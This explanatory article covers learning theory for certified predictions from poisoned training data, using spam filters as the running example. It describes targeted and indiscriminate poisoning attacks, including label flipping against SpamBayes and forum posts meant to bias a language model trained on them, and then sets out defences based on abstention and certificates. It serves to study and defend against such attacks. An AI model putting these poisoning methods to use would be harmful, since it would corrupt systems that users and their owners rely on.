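# Certified predictions from poisoned training data: when to abstain and how much coverage it costs

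## Background: learning from examples, poisoned data and the option to abstain

In certified prediction, a machine learning program attaches a guarantee to each label it predicts and gives no label where it has no guarantee. This is useful when someone may have tampered with the training data. The guarantee must then hold for every way an attacker could have altered up to a stated number of training examples. Some inputs admit no such guarantee, and how many there are depends on the size of the attack, the kind of rule the program is trying to learn and how the data are distributed.

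### Learning from labelled examples

In binary classification, a program sorts items into two groups. A mail filter, for instance, decides whether a message is spam (label 1) or legitimate (label 0). The program learns its rule from a training sample S of m examples, each a pair (x, y) of an item and its label. Theorists usually assume that the examples come independently from one unknown distribution, and that the test points, which are the items the program classifies later, come from the same distribution.

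A sample alone does not determine the labels of unseen items, because however those items are labelled, some function fits both those labels and the sample. The learner therefore needs a restricted set of candidate labelling functions, called its hypothesis class H. In the simplest setting, called realizable, H contains a true function h* that labels every item correctly. The learner is not told which member of H is h*.

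Thresholds on a line are the easiest hypothesis class to picture. Suppose every message has a suspicion score between 0 and 100, and the true rule is "spam if the score is at least t" for some unknown t. Each value of t is one hypothesis. Suppose the sample has five legitimate messages, with scores 8, 15, 22, 31 and 40, and five spam messages, with scores 52, 60, 71, 83 and 95. The threshold t = 45 labels all ten correctly. t = 55 mislabels the spam message at 52, so its empirical error, the fraction of training examples it gets wrong, is 1/10. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a hypothesis with the lowest empirical error. Here, ERM can choose any t above 40 and up to 52.

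A good fit to the sample is useful only if the classifier also predicts well on new items, and that depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single message at 30 either label, but no threshold can label a message at 30 spam and one at 70 legitimate. Linear separators, which divide d-dimensional space with a flat boundary, have VC dimension d + 1. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning a class whatever the distribution of the examples.

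### Poisoned training data

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the examples. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a training set to change what the learner does afterwards. Spam filters are an obvious target because they learn from strangers' emails and users' reports, and a spammer can supply both. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes several large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's filter around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails so that other malicious mail would later pass undetected.

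Some attackers want to make the whole classifier worse. Others care only about making it fail on one particular test point, which is called instance-targeted poisoning. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested both kinds of attack on SpamBayes, a widely used open-source filter. The indiscriminate attack used messages full of everyday words. Once SpamBayes had trained on them as spam, it treated those words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The focused attack used words that the attacker expected in one specific message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification 60% of the time.

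The same team then tested a defence. For each message that might enter the training set, they trained small filters with and without it and counted the errors on 50 other messages. Each message from the indiscriminate attack reduced the number of legitimate emails classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while harmless spam never reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two values caught every attack message and flagged no harmless ones. The defence failed against the focused attack because those messages target a future email, which the mail available for testing may not resemble.

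Overall accuracy is also a poor way to detect targeted attacks. According to NIST, operators can usually detect an indiscriminate attack by monitoring standard performance metrics, but targeted attacks are "notoriously challenging to defend against". *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) says targeted attacks are stealthy because they reduce performance only slightly. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) attacked several common types of classifier, including neural networks, and observed that methods with high standard accuracy (accuracy without an attack) might be more vulnerable.

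Targeting a particular prediction also lets an attacker cause more errors with the same number of false examples. Suppose a spam filter receives mail from 20 senders, each of whom sends only spam or only legitimate mail. It has 50 user reports on each sender, 1,000 in all, and labels each sender by majority. An attacker can falsify 30 reports, or 3% of the sample, and needs 26 to overturn one sender's majority. An attacker who must choose one set of false reports in advance can therefore change the label of only one sender. If all senders write equally often, this raises the error rate from 0 to 5%. But if the attacker can see which message is coming next before choosing which reports to falsify, they can use 26 false reports against that message's sender. They can do this for any message, so the error rate under targeted poisoning is 100%.

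Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) describe this concentration in general terms in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. If a class can label d equally common points independently of one another, an attacker who controls a fraction η of the whole sample controls a fraction of about dη of the examples at the target. They also explain that classical learning theory does not cover this case because it assumes that the training data and the test point are independent, and an attacker who sees the test point before altering the data breaks that independence.

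*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) counts a test point as an error if any permitted corruption of the sample, chosen with that point in view, makes the learner mislabel it. In the realizable setting, the lowest error a learner can guarantee on this measure is, up to constant factors, the VC dimension times the attacker's budget η. The 20 senders form a class of VC dimension 20, so a budget of 3% gives 0.6, and no cleverer rule than the majority vote would have saved the filter. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) also stresses that the defender does not know which test point the attacker has chosen, and so has to guard against an attack on essentially all of them.

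### Abstaining when the data are clean

An error rate is an average over test points, so the owner of the filter cannot use it to determine which predictions are sound. Allowing the learner to decline to answer can help the owner identify them. This idea is older than most of the work on poisoning and is easiest to understand on clean data.

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) wanted to teach a program complicated concepts in stages, with each lesson supplying inputs for the next. For example, a teacher can build up the tax-law concept of a dependent from simpler ones such as "my child or my parent". Because an undetected mistake in an early lesson would spoil the later ones, Rivest and Sloan let the program answer "I don't know" as well as "yes" or "no". They called a learner reliable if its program answers "yes" only on positive instances and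 "no" only on negative ones.

A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable, so Rivest and Sloan also required the program to be useful: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, it should answer "I don't know" on less than a fraction ε of instances. Their method keeps every candidate formula that fits all the examples seen so far and answers only when all the candidates give the same value. The true formula is always one of the candidates, so a unanimous answer is correct.

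*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this rule in general under the name of perfect selective classification. In the ten-message sample, the hypotheses consistent with the data are the thresholds above 40 and up to 52. They all label a message at 33 legitimate and a message at 77 spam, but they disagree about a message at 47. The agreement region of a set of hypotheses consists of the points that every hypothesis in the set labels the same way. Here it contains the scores up to 40 and from 52 upwards, and the scores strictly between 40 and 52 form the disagreement region. The learner predicts in the agreement region and abstains elsewhere. Its coverage is the share of test points that receive a prediction, which is 88% if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

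No rule that is certain never to err can cover more, because either label could be wrong at any point in the disagreement region. For example, the sample would look the same whether the true threshold were 45 or 50, but a message at 47 is spam in one case and legitimate in the other. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that this coverage is optimal for every hypothesis class. The best coverage such a rule can achieve on clean data is therefore one minus the probability of the disagreement region of the consistent hypotheses. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) uses this formula to sharpen earlier estimates of coverage.

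For thresholds the cost of perfection is small. With m evenly spread examples, the nearest one on each side of the true threshold lies, on average, about 1/m of the range away. The learner abstains on roughly 2/m of messages, or 0.2% when m is 1,000. For any finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that with probability at least 1 − δ

coverage ≥ 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where |H| is the number of hypotheses. A class of 100 hypotheses and a sample of 10,000 give coverage of at least 99.3% with 95% probability. The corresponding bound on the error of a learner that always answers contains ln |H|, about 4.6 in this example, where the coverage bound contains |H| itself. That gap is the price of never being wrong, and El-Yaniv and Wiener exhibited classes and distributions for which no rule avoids it, constant factors aside.

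Coverage can be far worse for infinite classes. Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, so ordinary learning from a modest sample works well. But El-Yaniv and Wiener placed the two kinds of example on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, and on this distribution the perfect rule has coverage zero for every sample size. A new point on an arc always sticks out beyond the sampled points on either side of it, so some consistent line can cut it off, and the disagreement region contains practically everything. The same rule for linear separators does have guaranteed coverage when the data come from a finite mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions.

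The classes that avoid such bad cases are those with a finite star number, which is a different quantity from the VC dimension. The star number of a class is the largest s for which there are s points and a central hypothesis in the class such that, for each point, another hypothesis in the class differs from the central one at that point and agrees with it at the other points. Thresholds have star number 2. Lines in the plane have an infinite star number because, however many points are placed on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) recounts that, for a learner that sees T clean examples one after another, the fraction of abstentions can shrink to zero under every distribution only if the star number is finite, and that the number of abstentions is then at most of order s log T.

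### What one false label does

The rule of unanimous agreement assumes that the true function fits the sample, and one corrupted label can make that assumption false. Suppose the true threshold is 45, and a spammer wants a message with score 50 to reach the inbox. On the clean sample, the learner abstains at 50. The spammer then gets the message at 52 reported as legitimate. The true threshold makes one mistake on the altered sample, so the learner discards it. The consistent thresholds are now those above 52 and up to 60, which all label a message at 50 legitimate, so the learner wrongly labels it legitimate instead of abstaining.

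A false label can also do a different kind of harm by contradicting the other examples. If the message at 22 is labeled "spam", no threshold fits all ten examples, so the rule has no hypotheses left to compare. Extra examples with correct labels cannot do either kind of harm, because the true function still fits them.

Rivest and Sloan noted briefly that their procedure could be adapted to a small amount of malicious noise, with somewhat weaker behaviour. Any such adaptation has to keep hypotheses that make a few mistakes on the sample, in case one of them is the true function. With more hypotheses, there are more points where at least two of them disagree, so the procedure makes fewer predictions.

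A learner can therefore get a stronger guarantee against error only by giving up coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe this trade-off for clean data as a curve, which runs from always answering with the lowest achievable error to never erring with whatever coverage that allows. With poisoned data, the strength of the guarantee also depends on how many corrupted examples it withstands and on whether it ensures that the predicted label is correct or only that the attacker could not have changed it.

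Low coverage makes a spam filter less useful because users have to sort the uncertain messages themselves. One defence that Nelson and colleagues tried against the indiscriminate attack readjusted the score thresholds for SpamBayes's "unsure" label. Legitimate mail no longer ended up as spam, but almost all of the actual spam was labelled "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages.

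## Choosing an attacker model and a guarantee

Every guarantee against poisoning assumes a limit on the attacker. An attacker model specifies which changes the attacker can make to the training set, how many they can make, and what they know when making them. If the owner of a spam filter sets the limit too low, a real attack can break the guarantee, but if they set it too high, very little can be guaranteed.

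### What the attacker may change

Gao and colleagues define separate attackers who can flip the labels of up to b examples, add up to b examples, remove up to b, or replace up to b of their choice with anything they like. Balcan and colleagues also study malicious noise, an older model in which each example independently has probability η of falling under the attacker's control. A clean-label attacker can only add correctly labeled examples.

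The filter with 20 senders, each labelled by the majority of 50 true reports, shows how much these differences matter.

| Attacker model | A situation it fits | Changes needed to mislabel one sender |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Users vote on mail that other people wrote | 26 |
| Adding | Fake accounts post reviews or reports | 51 |
| Removing | False complaints get true reports deleted | 50, which leaves no reports |
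| Replacing | The attacker controls machines that store the data | 26 |
| Malicious noise | Some randomly recruited contributors work for the attacker | About 48 of the 1,000 reports under the attacker's control |
| Clean-label addition | Anyone can submit items, and trusted staff label them | Impossible |

Flipping and replacing need the fewest changes because each one removes a true report and supplies a false one. An attacker who can only add reports has to add enough false ones to outnumber all 50 true ones. With a budget of 30 changes, an attacker can therefore mislabel any sender by flipping labels but none by adding reports. Balcan and colleagues describe malicious noise as roughly the power to add, and replacement as the power to add and remove. Assuming the attacker can only add also allows more coverage.

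Adding is the natural model for many online services. Chornomaz and colleagues give the example of a business that injects fake likes, shares and comments so that a social network shows its content to particular users. Hanneke and colleagues mention marketing campaigns that post in shopping forums so that a language model trained on the posts associates a product with good experiences. Replacement suits federated learning, in which many machines each hold part of the training data, because an attacker who controls a machine can alter or withhold everything on it.

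Attacker models also differ in what the attacker knows. In all the targeted models the attacker knows the test point, but only in some does the attacker know the learner's random choices. Gao and colleagues show how keeping those choices secret can help, using a learner that trains on a small random subset of the data. If an attacker has altered 100 of a million examples, a random subset of 100 contains an altered one with probability at most 1%. An attacker who knew which examples the learner would pick could alter those.

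### Justifying a budget

The owner has to work out the budget from how the data arrive rather than from the training set itself, because a well-poisoned sample can look just like a clean one. In federated learning, the budget is the number of examples on the machines that an attacker could plausibly take over. If a spam filter accepts at most five reports per account, an attacker with 60 accounts can file 300 reports, or 0.3% of a sample of 100,000. Without a cap on reports per account, the owner has no basis for such a figure.

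The owner also has to judge how fast the attacker's budget grows with the sample. Gao and colleagues proved that any class learnable from clean data remains learnable under targeted replacement if the budget grows more slowly than the sample, for example as √m. The error then tends to zero as the sample grows. If the attacker's accounts multiply as fast as everyone else's, η stays constant and more data may not help.

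### Low error while always answering

Suppose first that the filter must label every message and the owner wants few errors on targeted points. When some hypothesis fits the clean data, Hanneke and colleagues split the m examples into about 7ηm blocks, train a classifier on each block and take a majority vote. This achieves the optimal error, which is of order dη for a class of VC dimension d.

The attacker can alter ηm examples, so they can reach at most about one block in seven. For the majority to be wrong at a test point, at least 1/2 − 1/7 = 5/14 of the classifiers must be wrong there despite being trained on clean blocks. Each block has about 1/(7η) examples, and a good learner trained on that many clean examples has error of order dη. Since the average error of the untouched classifiers is of order dη, the share of test points where 5/14 of the classifiers are untouched and wrong is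 also of order dη.

This rate does not depend on the sample size, so ten times as much data gives no better guarantee if the attacker still controls the same fraction of it.

Gao and colleagues proved a result that at first seems to contradict this one. They consider linear separators and an attacker who can flip a constant fraction of the labels, however small. For any learner whose error on clean data tends to zero, there is a distribution on which this attacker can drive the error close to 100%. In their construction, half the data are positive and lie on a circle, and the other half are negative and lie on a parallel circle below it. To attack a point on the upper circle, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower circle. A tilted plane fits the altered data perfectly, so a learner that keeps fitting finer detail as the sample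 grows eventually mislabels the target.

The voting learner withstands this attack because its blocks are too small for its classifiers to learn such fine detail. But for the same reason, its error on clean data does not always shrink to zero as the sample grows. A learner that resists a constant fraction of corruption therefore loses some accuracy even without an attack.

A vote of many linear separators is usually not a linear separator, which can make it harder to interpret. Hanneke and colleagues also constructed a learner that outputs a single separator, with a guaranteed error of order d³η in d-dimensional space.

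### When no hypothesis fits perfectly

In the agnostic setting, even the best hypothesis in the class makes some errors on clean data. Theorists therefore measure a learner by its excess error, which is its error minus that of the best hypothesis.

Suppose each message from one sender has a 50% chance of being spam, so no filter that sees only the sender can have an error below 50%. The filter has 10,000 reports on this sender and predicts the majority label. In more than 99% of samples, the number of spam reports is within 150 of 5,000. An attacker who knows the next message's label and can alter 150 of the reports (1.5%) can therefore almost always make the majority label wrong, which raises the error from 50% to over 99%.

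Other deterministic rules have the same problem. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner there is a distribution on which an attacker can force at least about twice the error of the best hypothesis. They also found a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times that of the best hypothesis, plus a term of order dη.

A learner can do better by choosing its cut-off at random. Suppose the filter draws a cut-off between 40% and 60% and predicts spam if the share of spam reports exceeds it. The attacker can move the share by only 1.5 percentage points, which changes the prediction only if the cut-off lies in that gap. The error rises to about 57.5%. Even without an attack, the random cut-off increases the error when the sender leans one way. If 55% of the sender's messages are spam, the filter predicts "legitimate" a quarter of the time, and its error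 is 47.5% instead of 45%. A wider range of cut-offs makes attacks less effective but adds more of this error.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and η is the poisoning budget. Ignoring those factors and constants, the excess error is 10% for a VC dimension of 10 and a budget of 0.1%, compared with 1% when some hypothesis fits the clean data perfectly. Their learner picks a hypothesis at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as its training error rises. The technique comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence a program's output.

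They also showed that the random choices need not be secret. In the example, the attacker gains nothing by seeing the cut-off in advance, because the sender's habits do not depend on it and the share of spam reports will rarely be close enough to it for the attack to work. Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which an attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

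### Attacks that use only correct labels

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, studied an attacker who knows the test point and can add any number of correctly labelled examples. The true function still fits all the data, so this attacker cannot significantly raise ERM's overall error rate, but they can choose where the errors fall.

Suppose spam can arrive only during some unknown interval of the day, and there is actually no spam. One version of ERM predicts spam throughout the longest interval that fits the data. An attacker can make it mislabel a legitimate message at noon by adding correctly labelled legitimate messages at other times until the gap around noon is the longest one left. The same attack works for any time not already in the sample. Another version of ERM predicts spam only in the shortest interval that fits, and extra correct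 examples cannot make it mislabel anything it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

For linear separators in two or more dimensions, no rule solves the problem. In a three-dimensional example from Blum and colleagues, the clean data are all positive and lie on a circle where the true plane cuts a sphere. The attacker adds negative points on a mirror-image circle that touches the first one at the target. The learner cannot tell which circle is clean, and the target has the same label as the clean circle, so any learner mislabels it half the time.

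The problem becomes solvable if the clean data keep a minimum distance from the boundary, called a margin, but the sample may have to be very large. For data in a ball of radius 1 with every point at least 0.05 from the boundary, one of Blum and colleagues' methods needs a sample size proportional to 20 to the power of the dimension. That factor is 400 in the plane and about 10 trillion in ten dimensions. Another of their methods needs far fewer examples in the plane, but they proved that exponential growth with the dimension is unavoidable in general. Support vector machines, a standard way to fit linear separators with a wide margin, can need exponentially many examples to withstand even one added point.

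Limiting the number of added examples helps far more. If the attacker can add at most t examples, a sample of about dt/ε is enough to keep the targeted error below ε for any class of VC dimension d. The error is then about d times the attacker's fraction of the sample, which is the same rate as for arbitrary replacement. Blum and colleagues found classes for which no learner does better, so requiring the attacker to use correct labels does not improve the worst-case rate.

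A clean-label attacker who does not know the test point is much weaker. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) lets the attacker see the clean sample and add correctly labelled points, then measures error on a fresh test point. ERM keeps its usual guarantee, an error of order (d/m) log(m/d) for VC dimension d and m clean examples, however many points the attacker adds. Learners that achieve the optimal d/m on clean data lose that advantage. One of them, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, can have an error of 1/4 on a class of VC dimension 1 when the attacker doubles the sample. Three voting methods fall back to the ERM rate after a constant number of additions.

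These results all concern learners that cannot abstain. Edelman and Goel (2026) showed in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the option to abstain makes it possible to limit the total error for linear separators in the plane when examples arrive in a stream.

### Stability certificates

A stability certificate is a guarantee about a single prediction. In Gao and colleagues' definition, the learner outputs a label y and a number b, and no attacker with a budget smaller than b can change the label. The certificate must hold whether or not y is correct.

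The owner has only the training sample they received, which may already be poisoned. If the attacker replaced examples within the certified budget, replacing them again would restore the clean sample, so the learner would have given the same label without the attack. If the attacker added examples, the certificate has to cover removals, because removing the added examples restores the clean sample.

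This guarantee can hold even when a prediction is wrong. A learner that ignores its training data and labels everything negative can certify every prediction for any attack budget, because no attack can change its predictions. If it is used as a spam filter and 30% of messages are spam, 30% of its certified predictions are wrong. Balcan and colleagues use this learner to argue that stability is too weak a reason to trust a prediction.

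Gao and colleagues allow for this problem by also measuring how often a prediction is both correct and certified. Hanneke and colleagues relate stability to error more directly by bounding the error under targeted attack. It is at least the larger of the error on clean data and the share of points where an attacker can change the prediction, and at most their sum. If a filter has an error of 2% on clean data and an attacker can change its predictions on 10% of messages, the error under attack is between 10% and 12%. A stable filter is therefore good if it would have been accurate without the attack, but the certificate does not measure that accuracy.

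### Correctness certificates

Balcan and colleagues certify the label itself. Their learner receives a possibly corrupted sample S′ and outputs a pair (y, η) for each test point x, where y is a label and η is a budget. It is robustly reliable for S′ if the following holds at every x:

If the output is (y, η), and S′ differs in at most a fraction η of its examples from some sample that a function h* in H labels correctly, then y = h*(x).

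The certificate guarantees that the label is correct if the true function belongs to the hypothesis class and the attacker has altered at most a fraction η of the sample. This holds even if the attacker aimed every change at x. A negative η provides no guarantee and counts as abstaining.

In the earlier sample of ten messages, a message is spam if its score is above some unknown threshold. For a new message at 77, the learner can output (spam, 0.2). Any threshold that labels this message legitimate also mislabels the training messages at 52, 60 and 71. If the attacker altered at most two of the ten examples, the true threshold mislabels at most two of them, so it must label the new message spam. For a message at 33, the learner can output only (legitimate, 0), because a threshold of 32 would label that message spam and mislabel only one training message, the one at 40.

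The learner that always answers "negative" fails this definition. If the class contains a function that labels x positive, the clean data may have come from that function, and "negative" would be wrong. The learner may attach a non-negative budget to a label only if the sample rules out every function that labels x differently.

The attacker can still cause abstentions. For example, if they relabel the messages at 60 and 71 as legitimate, thresholds of 75 and 80 each make one mistake but classify the message at 77 differently, so the learner abstains there. Balcan and colleagues therefore define the robustly reliable region at budget η as the points that the learner certifies at that budget or higher, whichever permitted corruption the attacker chooses. An attacker within the budget can cause neither an error nor an abstention at these points.

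A strongly robustly reliable learner satisfies the definition for every sample, so its certificates do not depend on the data distribution or on which sample is drawn. A (1 − γ)-probably robustly reliable learner meets a weaker condition: for any true function in the class, with probability at least 1 − γ over the draw of the clean sample, every label it certifies at budget η or higher is correct, at every test point and after every corruption within η. This probability applies to the whole sample, not to each prediction. With γ = 5%, one clean sample in 20 may be bad, and a filter trained on a bad sample could issue many false certificates.

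The weaker version lets the learner use knowledge of the items' distribution. It is also the natural choice for malicious noise, where the number of examples the attacker controls is random.

A correctness certificate for replacements also covers additions and removals. If the attacker adds b examples, the true function makes at most b mistakes on the resulting sample, the same bound as for b replacements. Removing examples causes no mistakes, although it can reduce coverage.

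### Which guarantee to use

A filter that must put every message in either the inbox or the spam folder needs an error guarantee, because certificates don't help with messages that can't be certified. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the hypothesis class becomes more flexible. A linear filter with 1,000 word features has VC dimension d = 1,001, so a budget of only η = 0.1% makes dη about 1. The owner must also choose η before training, because it determines the number of blocks. A certificate instead gives a budget for each prediction, and the owner can decide afterwards whether it is large enough.

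Stability certificates are the most practical choice for complicated models such as neural networks, because they require no assumption about the true function. They are also useful when there is no true label. For example, a shop's recommendation engine has no single correct ranking of products, but the shop may still want evidence that a seller did not manipulate the rankings. The model's owner needs trusted test data to check that the stable predictions are also good.

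Correctness certificates justify their abstentions when an error does far more harm than a delay and a person can handle the uncertain cases. Their weakness is that they assume the true function belongs to the hypothesis class. If it does not, a certified label can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the data. The assumption is hard to defend for a bank predicting whether applicants will repay their loans, because repayment depends partly on events after the application. The bank could certify that an applicant had not manipulated the decision, but it could certify the prediction as correct only under a weaker definition of correctness.

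## Computing a certificate for one prediction

Balcan and colleagues based their learner on the fact that the true function makes at most one mistake on the received sample for each example the attacker altered.

### The agreement rule

Suppose the attacker altered at most b of the m examples in the received sample S′. The learner keeps every hypothesis in H that makes at most b mistakes on S′. If all of these hypotheses give the test point x the same label, the learner predicts that label and certifies it at budget b. Otherwise, it abstains at that budget.

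The proof that a certified label is correct starts from the true function h*, which labels every example in the clean sample correctly. The attacker changed at most b examples, so h* makes at most b mistakes on S′ and the learner keeps it. If all the kept hypotheses give x the same label, that label is correct because h* is one of them.

This argument works for every sample, so the learner is strongly robustly reliable.

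The rule also certifies as much as possible. Suppose two hypotheses each make at most b mistakes on S′ but disagree about x. For each hypothesis, changing the labels it gets wrong produces a sample that it fits perfectly and that differs from S′ in at most b examples. An attacker with budget b could have started from either sample and ended with S′, so any label certified at that budget would be wrong in one of the two cases.

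A larger budget keeps more hypotheses, which makes unanimity harder. The learner therefore does not need to know b in advance. It can find the largest budget at which the kept hypotheses still agree about x and output that number with the label. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) states the condition in a form that is easier to compute: every hypothesis that gives x the other label must make more than b mistakes.

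### Finding the budget with ERM

A class can contain infinitely many hypotheses, so the learner cannot check them one by one. It only needs the best hypothesis for each label. Balcan and colleagues find both by running ERM on a sample with extra copies of the test point:

1. Add m + 1 copies of the example (x, 0) to S′ and run ERM on the enlarged sample.
2. Count the mistakes that the resulting hypothesis makes on the original m examples, and divide by m. Call this error ε₀.
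3. Repeat with m + 1 copies of (x, 1) to find ε₁.
4. If ε₀ = ε₁, abstain.
5. Otherwise, output the label with the smaller error and the budget η = max(ε₀, ε₁) − 1/m.

The copies force ERM to give x the chosen label. A hypothesis that labels x as 0 makes no mistakes on the copies of (x, 0) and at most m on the other examples, while one that labels x as 1 makes m + 1 mistakes on the copies alone. ERM therefore returns a hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on S′ among those that label x as 0, unless H contains no such hypothesis. In that case the label must be 1, however many examples the attacker altered.

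Suppose the best hypothesis that labels a message spam makes 2 mistakes and the best one that labels it legitimate makes 9. With a budget of 2 to 8, the learner keeps only hypotheses that label the message spam. With a budget of 9, it also keeps one that labels the message legitimate. The largest budget it can certify is 8, one less than the larger number of mistakes. If both hypotheses made 9 mistakes, the learner could not keep one without the other at any budget, so it would have to abstain.

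### An example with 100 messages

Suppose the training set has 100 messages with suspicion scores 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 99.5. The true threshold is 50, and nobody has tampered with the data, so the first 50 messages are legitimate and the other 50 are spam.

A new message has a score of 58. A threshold of 50 labels it spam and makes no mistakes on the training set. Any threshold that labels it legitimate must be above 58, so it mislabels at least the eight spam messages from 50.5 to 57.5. The learner therefore outputs "spam" with a budget of 7 examples, or 7% of the training set.

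| Score of the new message | Fewest mistakes if labelled legitimate | Fewest mistakes if labelled spam | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 30 | Legitimate, budget 29 |
| 47 | 0 | 3 | Legitimate, budget 2 |
| 50.2 | 0 | 0 | Abstain |
| 58 | 8 | 0 | Spam, budget 7 |
| 90 | 40 | 0 | Spam, budget 39 |

If r training messages lie between the new message and the boundary, the learner certifies the label at budget r − 1. An owner who wants protection against five altered examples needs r to be at least 6. The learner then abstains on scores between 44.5 and 55.5, an interval that contains the ten training messages nearest the boundary. This interval is 11% of the range, compared with 1% for an owner who assumes the data are clean.

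Suppose a spammer wants a message with a score of 52 to reach the inbox, and gets the five spam messages from 50.5 to 54.5 relabelled as legitimate. The altered sample looks exactly like a clean one with a threshold of 55. A threshold that labels the new message spam makes at least three mistakes, on the messages at 52.5, 53.5 and 54.5, so the learner outputs "legitimate" with a budget of 2.

That label is wrong, but the certificate is still valid because it covers at most two altered examples and the spammer altered five. An owner who requires a budget of 5 would treat this message as uncertified. The spammer would have to alter at least six examples to get a wrong label certified at that budget.

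### Showing the evidence

The owner can justify a certificate by showing a few of the training examples. For the message at 58 in the clean sample, the six spam messages from 50.5 to 55.5 are enough to justify a certificate for a budget of 5, because any threshold that labels the new message legitimate mislabels all six. Anyone who accepts that the true rule is a threshold and that at most five examples are false can check the certificate without running ERM or seeing the rest of the data.

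Such a proof needs at least b + 1 examples, because no hypothesis can make more than b mistakes on b examples, but it can need many more. Suppose exactly one of 20 senders is a spammer, and the filter has no reports on sender 20. To prove that sender 20 is the spammer, the owner has to rule out each of the other 19. With a budget of 5, this takes six reports of legitimate mail for each, or 114 in all. This class has VC dimension only 1, so a class can be easy to learn and still need long proofs. By contrast, for linear separators whose boundary passes through the origin of d-dimensional space, Blum and colleagues showed that d examples are enough to prove any certifiable label if the data are clean.

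They also worked out how much data the learner needs before it can certify a given point. Consider all the hypotheses that mislabel x, and find the smallest share of items on which any of them differs from the true function. This share, written ε_x, measures how far x is from the boundary. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the true threshold is 50, it is 8% for a message at 58. A clean random sample lets the learner certify x at budget b with probability at least 1 − δ if its size is of order

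(b + d log(1/ε_x) + log(1/δ)) / ε_x,

where d is the VC dimension. They proved that this bound is the best possible in general, up to a constant factor.

The first term, b/ε_x, arises because the certificate requires the closest competing hypothesis to make more than b mistakes, and that hypothesis is wrong on only a fraction ε_x of the examples. Its error rate on a large clean sample is close to ε_x, so the learner cannot certify the message at 58 against an attacker who controls much more than 8% of the sample, however much data the owner collects. An attacker can lower this limit further by using the budget to block the certificate.

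### A warning sign

If the owner's assumptions are right, the true function makes at most b mistakes on the received sample, so the best hypothesis in the class also makes at most b. Suppose the owner assumes a budget of 5, but the best threshold mislabels 8 of the 100 training messages. Then the attacker altered at least 8 messages, the true rule is not a threshold, or honest users made labeling mistakes that no threshold fits perfectly, even without tampering.

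The learner then has no hypotheses left to compare at the owner's budget, and *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) leaves the certified region undefined. The five-step procedure still produces an answer, however. If the best hypothesis for one label makes 8 mistakes and the best for the other makes 20, it outputs a budget of 19. An owner who wanted protection against five altered examples might find this reassuring, even though the 8 mistakes contradict the owner's assumptions. The program should therefore report the smaller error along with the budget, and warn the owner if that error exceeds b/m.

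A small error does not show that the assumptions are right, as the attack on the message at 52 illustrates.

### The cost of computing certificates

The procedure runs ERM twice for every test point. The learner can avoid one of these runs by running ERM once, for all test points, on S′ without any copies. The resulting hypothesis has the lowest error on S′ in the class, so it is also the best of those that give x the same label. For each test point, the learner then only has to find the best hypothesis that gives x the other label.

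This still means retraining the classifier for every prediction, so a filter that handles 10,000 messages a day would need 10,000 daily training runs. Blum and Saless call this "generally impractical" even when ERM is efficient, and for some classes they avoid retraining by preparing tables in advance. Thresholds are also easy, because the program can sort the training messages once and record the number of mistakes at each possible cut-off.

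For many other classes, even one run of ERM is intractable. Balcan and colleagues note that there is no efficient general method for linear separators, so they designed a different algorithm for that class.

The same difficulty arises without an attacker. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, studied noisy data that no hypothesis fits perfectly. Their learner keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest, allowing for chance variation, and predicts where they all agree. Checking for agreement again means running ERM with the label of one point fixed. They describe this as difficult but say heuristics could approximate it.

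Approximation can make a certificate invalid. Suppose the best hypothesis with the other label makes 4 mistakes, but a heuristic search finds only one that makes 12. The learner would certify a budget of 11 when the correct figure is 3. A valid certificate at budget b requires proof that every hypothesis with the other label makes more than b mistakes. Ordinary neural network training does not provide this proof, because it looks for a good fit without proving that no better one exists. A heuristic can still safely justify an abstention. If it finds a hypothesis for each label that makes at most b mistakes, neither label can be certified at budget b.

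### Buying labels one at a time

So far, the learner has had a label for every training example. Labels can be expensive, for instance when they require an expert in a rare language. In active learning, the learner starts with a pool of unlabelled items and chooses which labels to buy.

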